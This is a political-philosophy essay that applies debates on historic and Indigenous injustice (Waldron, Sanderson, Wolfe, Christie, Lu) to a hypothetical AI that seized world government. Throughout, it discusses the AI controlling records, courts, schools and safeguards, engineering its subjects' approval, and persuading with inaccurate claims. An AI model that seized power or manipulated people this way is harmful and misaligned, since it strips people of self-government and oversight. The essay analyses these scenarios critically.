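Some of the rights in the bundle would mean little to a ruler of the whole world, because it would have no neighbours to keep from interfering and its only borders would be with space. The remaining territorial rights don't give the AI much of a claim to keep the land. In Copp's account, a state may restrict entry because its society needs this, for example to keep a public health insurance scheme from collapsing. A human government that took over the scheme would have just as good a reason to restrict entry.

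Suppose the AI has somehow acquired the whole bundle by year 100. The immunity protects it against other states and individuals, but Copp doesn't think it protects a state against its own people. If they voted unanimously, or even by an overwhelming majority, to abolish the constitution, the state would, with some provisos, lose its right to rule.

So the AI could be legitimate and still have no right to remain in power once its subjects had voted to end its rule. This is little help to the Maori, who can't outvote everybody else in New Zealand, but the AI's human subjects are nearly the whole electorate. They would have to organise a vote, which the AI could easily prevent, but if it did, it could hardly go on claiming to govern for the sake of the society's needs.

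### How people could tell

Waldron's argument and Copp's both depend on whether a government really serves the people it rules. Just as anyone can see whether a fire has gone out, people living under the AI can count their meals, compare death rates with old records, and notice that there hasn't been a war.

Other things are much harder for people under the AI's rule to judge. They may not be able to tell whether a disease the AI calls incurable really is, or whether human engineers could learn to run the power stations in five years. They may not know whether the AI avoids wars by good diplomacy or by making sure nobody wants anything enough to fight for it. If the AI is far more capable than all of them together, even a full explanation of its reasons may not help, because they couldn't tell a good explanation from one designed to satisfy them.

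People often rely on experts whose work they can't judge themselves. Most patients can't tell whether a surgeon is making the right cut, but they can ask another surgeon, look up how many of the surgeon's patients have died, or sue. These safeguards work because the surgeon doesn't control them. In the example, the AI controls all such safeguards, so people who look up its record see only what it has chosen to publish.

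The AI could give up some of that control. People could train their own, separate AI systems to examine its decisions. It might object that one of those systems could attempt a takeover, as it once did itself. A safer test would be to let a few cities govern themselves for ten years, with the AI on call for emergencies. The residents would learn things about their own abilities that they could not learn from a report. An AI that was governing for their benefit would have little to fear from the result, so if it refused every such test, that would be some evidence that it was not.

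The AI might be governing superbly even if nobody could confirm it. The fire-brigade argument depends on whether a government works, even if the people it governs can't tell. But a benevolent ruler and a careful manipulator could then look the same to everyone who had to decide whether to obey. The people of year 100 would have good reason not to accept the argument from a ruler that had removed every means of checking it.

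How serious this is depends on what the AI is doing. If supersession can be a matter of degree, as Waldron accepts, authority can pass in parts, just as a country can hand its monetary policy to a central bank and keep control of its courts. People can see whether the power stays on, so by year 100 they may have good reason to accept the AI's authority over the grid's voltage. They have much less reason to accept its authority over what schools teach or which questions go to a vote, because those decisions also affect whether anyone can ever tell how well it governs.

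## Indigenous and structural replies: the injustice has not ended

Waldron's examples from New Zealand begin with seizures of land in the nineteenth century, and he asks what is left of those wrongs today. Many Indigenous writers object to this framing because, they say, the states that took the land are still wronging the people they took it from. If so, those people's claims need not have survived since 1840, because new ones arise all the time.

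On this view, we would have to ask in the AI's case too whether it ever stopped committing the wrong of year 0 before asking whether that wrong has faded by year 100.

### Sanderson on Waldron's three arguments

In *Against Supersession*, Douglas Sanderson (2011), a member of the Opaskwayak Cree Nation, rejects all three arguments he finds in Waldron. He thinks each fails partly because Waldron overlooks the wrongs that Indigenous people suffer now.

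The first argument was that nobody can know what would have happened without the injustice. Sanderson reduces how much we need to know by considering only the injured parties. He doesn't want to restore the whole world to what it would have been, with everyone's losses made good and all unjust gains removed, and he doubts that anyone could. By the injured parties he means Indigenous groups, not their individual members. An individual owner might have gambled his farm away, but a nation is much less likely to have lost land that it holds in common across generations. Sanderson thinks Indigenous nations would very probably never have sold their land, because the idea of selling it can hardly be translated into their languages, though his argument doesn't depend on this.

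Sanderson also considers a wrongdoer who can prove that the thing he took would otherwise have perished. He leaves open who would then have the better claim to it, because land doesn't usually perish. An AI could try this defence, since governments sometimes collapse, but saving something doesn't entitle the rescuer to keep it, as when someone carries a painting out of a burning house.

The second argument was that entitlements fade as people build lives without what they lost. Sanderson points out that in common law, someone who finds a lost thing gets a title good against everyone except someone with an earlier title. So a title doesn't lapse merely because its owner is absent. This gives his argument less support than it needs, because the same legal tradition lets squatters acquire land after enough years, and Waldron is asking which of these rules is just.

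Sanderson's better reply is that the attachment may not have faded at all. He quotes Waldron's admission that a claim to land at the centre of a way of life "may be as credible a hundred years on". Many Indigenous people see themselves and their land as stewards of each other, with duties on both sides. Losing possession doesn't end that relationship, any more than emigration ends the relationship between parents and children. Sanderson adds that stewards are also owners, so nobody can dismiss their claim by saying they were only looking after the land.

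On the third argument, Sanderson agrees that circumstances have changed, but he thinks we still have to deal with the injustice in present circumstances, and that this will involve hard choices and probably some sacrifice. He also cites the philosopher Cara Nine, who argues that changed circumstances could at most give newcomers a right to live in a territory, not political authority over it.

Nine's point is the most damaging to an AI ruler, because authority is exactly what the AI wants to keep.

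### A structure, not an event

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe gave this objection its best-known form. *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe 2006) describes colonisers who come to stay, try to dissolve the native societies, and build a new society on the land they take. Because the new society needs the land permanently, Wolfe concluded that "invasion is a structure not an event". A later essay, *A Structure, Not an Event*, takes its title from this phrase.

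Wolfe uses "elimination" to mean getting rid of native people *as* natives, which a state can do by killing, removing or assimilating them. He distinguishes settler colonialism from genocide, although he thinks it has often led to genocide. He thinks the main motive for elimination is access to territory, and that race is secondary.

A wrong can continue in two ways. The heirs of a man who stole a farm in 1860 may still hold it, or they may take another field every ten years. Waldron accepts that wrongs continue in the first way, but thinks changed circumstances can end them. Changed circumstances can't so easily excuse new takings. During a drought, F's people may drink at G's waterhole, but the drought doesn't also entitle them to take G's goats.

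Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political theorist, thinks the colonial case is of the second kind. Waligore, in *Redress for Colonial Injustice*, quotes his description of settler-colonial societies as "territorially acquisitive in perpetuity". If Coulthard is right, an argument about people who need what they already hold covers only part of what is happening.

In 2022 the philosopher Esme Murdock applied Wolfe's idea to government. She criticizes Waldron's claim that circumstances can supersede sovereignty, arguing that it belongs to a tradition in Western liberal thought that places both settler injustice and Indigenous nations in an irrecoverable past. She also objects that he assumes the existing state's functions are the right ones without consulting Indigenous thinkers. Many American institutions don't work for Indigenous or Black people, she says, and some grew out of institutions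 meant to oppress them. Her example is the police, which she traces to slave patrols.

This is a serious problem for the comparison of a government to a fire brigade. If the brigade has been starting fires on one side of town, we can't judge it by how quickly it puts out fires on the other.

Kuokkanen and Maddison (2025), in *Reclaiming democracy through Indigenous self-determination*, likewise ask what a "functioning country" means where Indigenous peoples are still oppressed. They argue that extending Indigenous rights would make democracy more inclusive, though these rights are often presented as a threat to it. On their view, a state that holds regular elections and keeps public services running may still be functioning badly.

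### Whether Waldron's reply answers Murdock

In *Supersession*, his 2022 reply to critics, Waldron grants much of this, accepting that continuing settler injustice may prevent the present regime from functioning adequately. But he replies to Murdock, as he did to Spinner-Halev, that this bears on whether supersession has occurred, not on whether the thesis is true. He had already written in 1992 that from the possibility of supersession "it does not follow that it always happens", a passage the Inuvialuit scholar Christie quotes in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*. Waldron also denies Murdock's claim that he called reparations discriminatory.

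Waldron is right as a matter of logic. Showing that it has rained all year doesn't refute the claim that F's people may stay *if there is a drought*.

But the reply relies on a mere possibility, which can't support the stronger conclusions Waldron has drawn, such as that sovereignty shouldn't simply revert to the peoples who lost it. To support that conclusion, he has to show that the existing state isn't still wronging those peoples, and Murdock gives reasons to think that it is.

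Waldron could answer that some of Murdock's reasons prove too much, because if every institution with an oppressive predecessor counted as a continuing wrong, no wrong could ever end. A police force that began as slave patrols might, after long reform, treat everyone equally, and its origins would then be only of historical interest. So Murdock needs to show that present institutions still do some of the oppressive work of their predecessors.

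In some cases the injustice has plainly continued. Waligore describes *Oliphant v. Suquamish Indian Tribe*, in which the US Supreme Court held in 1978, more than a century after most of the land seizures, that tribal governments had no inherent jurisdiction over crimes that non-Indians commit on reservations. The ruling restricted who may govern on Indigenous land, and as a result these crimes go largely unpoliced. Native American women suffer sexual violence at 2.5 times the rate of other women in the country, and offenders from outside know that they will probably get away with it. In 2012 the Senate passed a measure to restore some tribal jurisdiction over domestic and dating violence.

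Murdock also objects that the changes that are supposed to supersede the injustice include the growth of the settler state itself. Waldron's third waterhole scenario answers this well when the change is the presence of new people, because a thirsty child needs water however she came to be there. Institutions don't have needs of this kind, so a government can't cite its own existence as the new circumstance that entitles it to go on governing, though it can cite the people who would suffer if it suddenly stopped.

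So Waldron's reply defends the thesis, but not his argument about sovereignty in the countries Murdock has in mind. For those countries, he has to defend the present state on the basis of how it treats Indigenous peoples now.

### If the disadvantage disappeared

Once the argument is about present conduct, the past may seem unnecessary. If a bad rule about jurisdiction puts Indigenous women in danger, we can object to the rule without mentioning the nineteenth century. Theorists of enduring and structural injustice disagree about what history adds.

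Jeff Spinner-Halev gives history a fairly modest role. In *From Historical to Enduring Injustice*, Spinner-Halev (2007) proposed that we concentrate on injustices that have roots in the past and continue today. In *Enduring injustice*, Spinner-Halev (2012) concedes that current injustice matters more than past injustice, but thinks it a mistake to treat long-standing injustices like any others. Liberal societies expect to overcome injustice by extending rights to everyone, and long-standing injustices are cases where this progress has failed. History is useful here for understanding what kind of injustice we face and how we might end it, rather than for assigning responsibility.

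A review of Spinner-Halev's *Enduring Injustice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains that many of these cases began with a *radical* injustice, such as exile, the loss of land or culture, or life under terror. The victims find it hard to feel "at home in the world", and they feel cut off from their rulers and unable to change anything in their own interest. Spinner-Halev studies the history of an injustice to help remedy it in the present, so he would no longer need that history once the injustice had ended.

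Catherine Lu, a Canadian political theorist, is more explicit about when claims for repair end. She builds on the American philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone who takes part in social processes with unjust results shares a responsibility to reform them, whether or not they are to blame. In *Justice and Reconciliation in World Politics* (2017), as Waligore reports it, Lu argues that if a historic injustice stops contributing to oppression, exclusion or unjustified privilege today, it can "no longer serve as a justification for special reparative measures". She allows few exceptions. Even while the effects last, she doesn't think injustices with historical roots necessarily have priority over others, whereas Young gave them extra weight.

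Lu is also stricter than Young in holding that a state can owe compensation if it fails to reform structures that leave people exposed to crime. Her example is Canada, where Indigenous women are murdered or go missing at four times the rate of other women. The state may owe something to the victims' families even if it had no part in the killings.

Waligore thinks Lu treats the matter as settled too early. He imagines a South Africa where Black people no longer suffer any structural disadvantage, but white Afrikaners still hold a great deal of land that their ancestors stole intending to pass it on to them. He thinks these Afrikaners could still have a duty to give some of it up. He adds that it matters who provides redress and why. If Tom steals Jerry's bike and Bob gives Jerry another one, Jerry has a bike, but his relationship with Tom has not improved.

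The land example is persuasive. Being comfortably off is no reason to lose something that somebody stole from your family.

In *Injustice and the reproduction of history* (2019), the Italian political theorist Alasia Nuti tries to avoid the choice between past and present. She argues that an unjust history can persist through change because societies keep reproducing it in new forms. Her main case is women in countries whose laws now treat the sexes equally. The old legal exclusions are gone, but women are still in a position those exclusions helped create. She proposes reparations, policies that transform the present structure, and what she calls counter-historical institutional interventions (roughly, changes in how institutions deal with the past). According to LSE's *Book Review* (2019), the three are meant to work together, partly because women differ greatly in power and a single remedy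 could favour those who already have the most.

*Structural injustice and the significance of the past* credits Nuti with successfully bringing backward-looking concerns into a structural account. For her, the present inequality is the old injustice in a later form, a closer connection than Spinner-Halev or Lu needs. But in her framework, past wrongs matter only if societies still reproduce them. If a society really stopped reproducing them, she would seem to have no more reason than Lu to continue redress, and Waligore's Afrikaners would be just as hard a case for her.

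Garner (2024), in *A troubled inheritance*, treats all three as versions of one approach and argues that it does not adequately explain what links the living to past wrongs. Garner proposes instead that agency can be inherited through social learning. The example case needs no such link on the wrongdoer's side, because the AI that seized power still exists.

### Two versions of year 100

Suppose first that in year 100 the AI still decides everything and nobody can remove it. Besides keeping what it took in year 0, it denies a say in government to each person who turns eighteen. If people have a right to that say, the wrong continues in the second of the two ways, as a series of new takings, and on Waldron's own terms changed circumstances can't yet have superseded it.

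If the AI objected that nobody minds its rule, Lu's idea of *structural indignity* would offer a better reply than Spinner-Halev's account of radical injustice. People suffer structural indignity when they can't adequately take part in the struggle over what a just society would be. That is true of everyone the AI rules, even those who are very fond of it. The radical injustices that Spinner-Halev describes leave people estranged from the world they live in, but people who grew up under the AI may feel at home in it. If the injustice consisted in estrangement, the AI could end it by using education and culture to make people feel at home.

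The girl's complaint doesn't depend on the seizure, so in this version history matters mainly for the remedy, much as Spinner-Halev says. Someone has to find out which skills people lost and which records the AI altered, and the AI has to help because it is responsible for both.

In the second version, the AI holds free elections in year 80. Courts can now overrule it and parliament can switch it off. But the whole world has one parliament and one code of law, and the AI designed both before anyone could vote on them. By year 100 no group is poorer or less safe than any other.

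Most people would have little to complain about, because an institution that people could get rid of but choose to keep is theirs, even if they got it from an invader. Napoleon's armies brought his civil code to the Rhineland, and when Prussia took over the region in 1815, many Rhinelanders fought to keep the code. It stayed in force until 1900.

Much depends on "could". If the constitution can't be amended without the AI's agreement, the AI has given back the government but kept the most important power. People who have learned only the AI's way of doing things may also vote for it repeatedly because they can't imagine another, which is a less obvious danger of the kind Nuti describes. Equal votes alone won't remove that danger.

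Small nations have a further complaint. Estonia had about 1.3 million people and its own state in year 0. In a parliament of 1,000 members for eight billion people, Estonia's share would be less than a fifth of one seat. Each Estonian has the same vote as everyone else and is no worse off than a Brazilian or a Dane. But Estonians used to govern themselves, and they no longer do because the AI merged them with everyone else by force.

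A blog post for the Socio-Legal Studies Association argues that democracy and the rule of law aren't enough to give Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States legitimate rule over Indigenous communities, because of how these states came to rule them.

Here the past matters even after the disadvantage has gone. If Estonians had joined the world parliament by referendum, they could hardly object to it. Lu would find this hard to deny. To explain why Indigenous peoples should govern themselves as groups, and not merely vote as individual citizens, she appeals to their forced incorporation into states. Waligore objects that her account of the present therefore depends on the past more than she allows.

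The remedy needn't restore the world of year 0. If Estonians still think of themselves as a people, they could vote freely on whether to govern themselves again. If they chose to stay in the world parliament, with a right to reconsider, most of this complaint would be gone.

### How far the comparison with colonised peoples goes

That remedy would be far too little for most colonised peoples. Wolfe makes territory the essential element of settler colonialism, but the AI in the example has no settlers to house. It needs some land for data centres and power stations, but nearly everyone can stay where they are, speak the language they grew up with and bring up their own children. By contrast, Canada took Indigenous children from their parents and put them in residential schools, where staff punished them for speaking their own languages. A referendum can't bring back a language that has no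 speakers left, or give someone who grew up without her family the childhood she lost.

Land also differs from what the AI took. People valued the armies and payment systems for their usefulness. On Sanderson's account, an Indigenous nation has a relationship with its land, so equally good land elsewhere won't replace what it lost.

In a case closer to the colonial ones, an AI might teach every child in one language because this was efficient, and thousands of languages could die out within a century without anyone having banned them. It might also move people into cities that were easier to supply. Wolfe's idea of elimination includes assimilation, so it could cover this case even if the AI never meant anyone harm.

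In one respect, the AI's subjects in the first version have lost more than colonised nations, which often kept some institutions of their own. The Gitksan and Witsuwit'en of British Columbia still had clan lands with exact boundaries, and rules about trespass and sharing, when they took the province to court over their title. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that oral history could count as evidence and set out a test for Aboriginal title. The AI's subjects have no governments left to bring such a case and no independent court to hear it.

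Using these histories to think about an imaginary machine is also uncomfortable. *A Structure, Not an Event* warns that scholars who cite Wolfe while ignoring Indigenous people can contribute to another kind of elimination. A discussion of AI takeover can easily do this by treating the whole human race as the colonised and forgetting who was colonised already. Some of the people the AI overthrew would have been Maori or Cree, living under governments that their ancestors never chose.

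## Who decides which changes count

Under the supersession thesis, changed circumstances can end an injustice, but the thesis includes no test for which changes count. In Waldron's story, a drought entitles F's people to stay at G's waterhole. They presumably couldn't stay just because they had taken up swimming, or because they looked after the water better than G did. We need a standard of justice to distinguish the drought from these other reasons, in this case one that gives weight to need. Waldron acknowledged this in 1992, when he wrote that "everything depends on which circumstances are taken to be morally significant".

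Neighbours who share a standard for deciding which changes count can apply it together. A state and the people whose land it took may not share one, and then it matters a great deal whose standard they use. An AI and its subjects could have the opposite problem, since the subjects might accept the AI's standard only because the AI taught it to them.

### A standard written by one side

Gordon Christie's *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals* (2022) looks at how this works in British Columbia, where he teaches law. He refuses to argue about whether Waldron is right, which he calls a "rabbit hole", because anyone who joins that argument has already accepted a particular idea of property. In the accounts Waldron draws on, people come to own land by working it or making it part of their lives, and they pass it on by consent. Many Indigenous traditions begin instead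 from responsibilities that bind people to each other and to everything around them. Someone who starts there may think differently about whether anyone can give land up and which later events could weaken a claim to it. Christie finds almost none of this thinking in the debate, even among Waldron's opponents.

So he asks what effect supersession arguments have in practice. Colonial governments signed few treaties in British Columbia, and Indigenous peoples never ceded most of the province. For more than a century, Canadian courts held that these peoples had only a weak right to use their land, dependent on the Crown's generosity. The courts' position began to change in 1973. In the Gitksan and Witsuwit'en case of 1997, the Supreme Court held that Aboriginal title was a substantial property right and had existed since the Crown asserted sovereignty. This meant that the Crown had been breaking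 Canadian law for generations.

Christie rejects the worry, which a follower of Waldron might have, that the court ignored 150 years of change and was about to upset everybody else's property. In 2019 only one piece of land in Canada was held under Aboriginal title. It belonged to the Tsilhqot'in, and the case had cost them tens of millions of dollars. A nation must prove its title by a test that Canadian judges wrote, and governments can still infringe the title for a good enough reason. In 1997 the court gave "the settlement of foreign populations" as an example of such a reason, so the settlement that dispossessed these peoples can also justify limiting the right they win back.

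Christie concludes that the courts are replacing Indigenous law with a version of Indigenous claims that the state can manage, and that academics who write about supersession are helping them. He thinks supersession may be a useful idea among people who share an understanding of law and justice, but that nobody should apply it to relations between Indigenous peoples and the Crown.

Aboriginal title has become less marginal since he wrote. In 2024 British Columbia recognised the Haida Nation's title to the islands of Haida Gwaii. In 2025 a court there found that the Cowichan Tribes hold title to land near Vancouver, some of it privately owned, and the province appealed. These developments make it harder to say that such claims pose no threat to other people's interests. But the Cowichan, too, had to meet a test set by Canadian law and applied by a Canadian judge.

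Christie is less convincing about motives. He suggests that scholars who defend supersession may be protecting their own interests as beneficiaries of colonialism. Some may be, but that wouldn't make them wrong about the drought. And if a standard were worthless because one society produced it, nobody could use any standard, including Christie. His own starts from the value of a rich and diverse natural world, and a logging company could reject it as easily as he rejects Waldron's.

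His case is much stronger if read as a complaint about who is judging. When two farmers dispute a boundary, it is unfair for one of them to write the rules of evidence, hear the case and keep a power to overrule the result, even if the rules are good.

The complaint also counts more against Waldron's argument from attachment than against his argument from need, which has a better chance of being fair to both sides. Two peoples with very different laws may both hold that people should share water with someone dying of thirst. They are less likely to agree that a family's tie to a valley weakens once the family has lived elsewhere for a century.

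Suppose that in year 90 the AI sets up a tribunal where towns can apply to govern themselves. The AI writes the test, appoints the judges, and can overturn any decision that would interfere with efficient administration. After ten years, only one small town has won. The AI could cite the tribunal as proof that it takes the past seriously, but people would have good reason to be unimpressed, even if they found no fault in the test.

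### Strict rules for other people's land

In 1992 Waldron wrote that anyone who defends historic reparations almost has to rely on Nozick to some extent. In 2003 he asked what supporters of Indigenous claims were doing with principles borrowed from John Locke and Hugo Grotius. The American political theorist Burke Hendrix answered in 2022 that they were using the principles everyone around them uses.

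In the United States or Canada, a landowner doesn't normally lose her title because the population has grown or because somebody else needs the land more. A buyer needs her consent, her family's title doesn't weaken over time, and she may own far more than her neighbours. Squatters can legally acquire land, but Hendrix suggests that an owner who ignores them for long enough has arguably abandoned it. He calls these property practices "pseudo-Nozickean". Indigenous peoples can appeal to them without believing Nozick's theory.

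Hendrix accepts that the supersession thesis is correct in the abstract. He asks what egalitarians should support if they expect people to keep applying it selectively. For example, a family might own 50,000 acres that its ancestors bought cheaply after the army drove a tribe away. When the tribe asks for land, people say that times have changed and that land must now serve everyone's needs, but nobody tells the family to share with the landless. There will be inequality whoever wins, so egalitarians have to choose whom it should favour, and Hendrix thinks they should generally side with the tribe. He briefly extends the argument to claims to political authority.

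Hendrix's argument is persuasive as long as the double standard lasts. If the society began redistributing everyone's land according to need, the tribe could no longer claim an exemption on this ground. So the argument is about fairness in an imperfect society, and it doesn't show that strict titles are just.

An AI could easily apply a double standard of this kind. Its courts might say that nobody may ever take a data centre from it without its consent, and also that the human claim to self-government lapsed long ago. People could then fairly hold the AI to its own strict rule. It could avoid this by treating every holding as open to revision when circumstances change, but then its control of government would be open to revision too.

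In his 2022 reply, Waldron grants Christie that his account is thin and should include Indigenous understandings of how people and land are connected. He grants Hendrix that political and legal structures often leave Indigenous peoples little choice but to argue in Nozick's terms. In a note he also quotes Nozick's warning that nobody can use Nozick's theory to condemn a particular scheme of redistribution unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify it. This warning makes it harder for landowners to use Nozick's theory against the tribes.

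Waldron doesn't give up the thesis, however. Christie wants people to stop using the idea of supersession in this setting altogether, which goes much further than adding Indigenous ideas to Waldron's account. Waldron can also agree that it is fair for a tribe to invoke a strict rule while still thinking the rule is bad. And he resists a view he finds in several of his critics, that newcomers' rights must always be somewhat weaker because of how they got them, even after full supersession.

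### Judges the ruler has taught

Unlike Indigenous peoples, who have their own standards to set against the state's, the AI's subjects may have no standards independent of the AI's. Suppose that in year 100 it asks everybody whether its rule is just, and nine out of ten sincerely say yes. The AI taught them to read and chose what they read, so their answer might not be good evidence that its rule is just.

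Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* if someone formed it by adjusting to what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster distinguished the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, from someone who deliberately trains herself to want less. The difference is that the fox doesn't notice his preferences changing. The economist Amartya Sen worried about people deprived for so long that they stop complaining. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. The widows were probably no healthier, but they had learned to expect less.

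The AI's subjects really are healthy, so they haven't adapted in that way. But they may have adapted to having no say in government. For example, a woman who has never met anyone with a vote may sincerely feel no need to vote.

But a preference isn't mistaken just because it suits someone's circumstances. Most children who want to be astronauts later give up the ambition, and they are right to. The diagnosis is also easy to abuse, since colonial officials usually found it easy to explain away what colonised people said they wanted. The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), therefore reserves the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that conflict with someone's basic flourishing and would probably change under better conditions. Even then, she thinks outsiders should discuss these preferences with the people who hold them instead of overruling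 them.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. He called this the *critical theory principle*. If a king has every child taught that God chose him, he can't later cite their belief as support for his rule.

Read broadly, the principle would discount almost any approval of a political system, because even Danish children learn to approve of democracy in state-funded schools. Williams knew that it is hard to show when power has produced a belief. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he proposed asking whether people would give up the belief if they understood how they came to hold it. A Dane who looked into the history of her school curriculum would probably still approve of democracy, partly because she has heard opposition politicians,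 foreign newspapers and her own relatives criticize the government all her life.

We can also ask whether the AI's schools would have produced the same approval if it had governed badly. If so, the approval is very weak evidence of how well the AI governs, even if it does govern well.

So people's approval in year 100 is weak evidence that the AI has a right to rule, because the AI may have engineered that approval, much as it may have engineered their dependence on it. But the weakness of this evidence doesn't count against the AI's rule, and the nine in ten who approve might be right.

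Discounting their verdict doesn't give anyone else the right to decide for them, either. If a few dissidents overthrew the AI against the wishes of nearly everyone, they too would be seizing power without authorization. They also couldn't claim that the people of year 0 were neutral judges, because those people too had grown up under governments that taught them to approve of their institutions, and some may have been prejudiced against any ruler that wasn't human. It would be better to change the conditions in which people form their views and then ask them again.

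### Fourteen minutes and a lifetime

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well current AI systems can persuade people, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

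The AI systems changed opinions more than every group of people they competed with. In the first experiment, they beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points. They beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. About eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a debater.

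In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI raised about 21 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

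But most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 of the participants. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to almost nothing. By then, neither had a detectable effect on donations.

This shows very little about what an AI could do by bringing up several generations. The participants were adults who already had opinions, and they talked briefly to a stranger about things like government policy, not about who should rule them. The effect may have decayed because lasting changes of opinion are hard to produce by any method, or because participants' friends and newspapers kept reminding them of what they used to think. In year 100, friends and newspapers would remind people of what the AI had taught them. Hackenburg and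 colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

East Germany may be a better guide. Its rulers controlled the schools and press for forty years, yet in 1989 huge crowds still demanded free elections. But the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification East Germans wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did. They estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. So a regime can shape what people think a government is for even if it fails to win their support. Most East Germans could watch West German television, while the AI's subjects would have nothing like it.

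### What an independent verdict would take

People's verdict would be worth having only if the AI gave up control over the things they need to reach it.

The people deciding which changes count would first need records that the AI can't alter. Since people are bad at spotting false claims in conversation, they have to be able to look things up. Paper archives from before the takeover would help, as would testimony from people who saw it happen. For much of the following century, the AI's own logs may be the only source, so independent engineers would have to check them for gaps. Several groups could then keep separate copies and compare them to detect changes. Preserving the records may also be part of what the AI owes.

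Children would need teachers whom the AI doesn't train, appoint or pay, and who are free to teach the case against it. The first of these teachers would have grown up under the AI themselves, so the schools might take a generation or two to become really independent. Pupils who had learned to judge rulers only by the AI's standard of health and prosperity would probably go on approving of the AI, however honest the figures were. The schools would therefore also have to teach that people have judged rulers in other ways, including under Indigenous laws, and prepare pupils to argue about whether prosperity has any bearing on the right to rule.

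Adults would need a forum that the AI doesn't run or monitor, and they would have to know that nobody would punish them for saying the AI should go. The AI should be able to argue its case, because it knows things that nobody else does, but it might have to use short messages sent at human speed, with time for others to check its claims. These limits were enough to bring the AI systems of 2026 down to the debaters' level, but they might not be enough for a system that can run a civilisation.

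People would also have to write the question themselves and be able to carry out the result. If the AI asked "Are you satisfied with your government?" and then ignored the answer, the vote would only be a survey. If some cities had already tried governing themselves, voters could compare the AI's rule with self-government.

The difficulty is that all of this would exist by the AI's permission. An institution that starts that way can still become independent. The British occupation authorities set up a broadcaster in Hamburg after the Second World War and handed it over to a German director in 1948, and a listener in 1955 had no reason to think Britain was still choosing the news. But the British had given up control. An AI that commands every army could close the new schools whenever it disliked what they taught, and the teachers would know it. They couldn't be fully independent until the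 AI had given up some of its means of force as well.

Suppose the AI did all this from year 100, and in year 140 a large majority voted to keep it in office, with the right to change their minds later. It would be hard to dismiss that vote as a product of the AI's power, even though the AI had raised their grandparents. But if the Maori or the Cree had kept their own laws and judged the AI by them, they might reach a different verdict, and the majority couldn't settle the matter for them by outvoting them.

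## Which debts survive: restitution, compensation and the wrong itself, 2021 to 2025

A free vote in year 140 could settle who governs from then on, but it wouldn't compensate anyone for what the AI did in year 0. In 1992 Waldron set such debts aside as a separate question, which several philosophers have tried to answer since 2021.

### Getting the thing back

Harrison thinks that Waldron conflated reparation with restitution. The stated topic of the 1992 article is reparation, and it uses that word almost throughout, mentioning restitution only once. Yet its argument about need mainly shows that people may not be able to get their land back, which is a matter of restitution.

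Restitution is the return of the very thing that someone took. Anyone who now holds it can make restitution, even if he is innocent, and he needn't deal with the owner. A car thief makes restitution if he leaves the car outside your house at night and drops the keys through the door. Reparation is what a wrongdoer owes the person he injured because he injured her, and nobody else can discharge that debt for him. It often includes money, but it can also include admitting that he had no right to treat her that way.

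Changed circumstances can block restitution when it would kill people, as in the drought, but very few kinds of reparation would do that. Harrison suggests reserving government posts for the victims' group, giving its members special help, or setting up a fund that the wrongdoers pay into. Even if both groups were so poor that any transfer would be fatal, the wrongdoers could still apologise. He also suggests that New Zealand's government could help Maori groups buy land in their old holdings when it comes up for sale. This would return some of their land without evicting anyone.

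Harrison also warns against treating repair as all or nothing. Suppose that full repair requires an apology, new institutions and a large transfer of land, and that the land can't change hands for another thirty years. If partial repair doesn't count, the difficulty over land removes the duty to apologize as well. Harrison would have the wrongdoer start with whatever is possible now and transfer the land when it can. An AI in year 60 could use the all-or-nothing view to argue that it owes nothing today because it can't hand over the power stations tomorrow.

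In a note, Harrison draws on Nine's distinction between living in a territory and governing it, and concludes that circumstances are less likely to block the return of sovereignty than the return of property.

### What goes on the bill

Waldron accepted much of this in his 2022 reply to critics, where he distinguished four things a wrongdoer might owe:

1. Restitution of what he took.
2. Damages for the original act.
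3. Something like interest, if he doesn't pay the damages when they are due.
4. Compensation for continuing to withhold the thing. Waldron treats this as the same injustice happening over and over, with a new debt each time.

Changed circumstances can end the claim to restitution. They also stop new debts from building up for withholding what was taken, because keeping it is no longer unjust. But they don't cancel existing debts, which can continue to accrue interest.

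An invented example shows how large these debts can get. In year 0 the AI seizes a harbour from the fishing town that owns it, doing 100 units of damage. Each year without the harbour costs the town another 5 units, which the AI owes at the end of that year. Unpaid sums grow at 2 per cent a year, compounded. By year 60 so much of the world's food passes through the harbour that the town can no longer demand it back, so the AI stops incurring the yearly debt of 5 units.

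If the AI has paid nothing by then, it owes

100 × 1.02⁶⁰ + 5 × (1.02⁶⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.02 ≈ 328 + 570 = 898 units.

The 328 is the original damage with interest, and the 570 is sixty yearly charges, each with interest from its due date. If the AI still doesn't pay, the debt reaches about 1,984 units by year 100.

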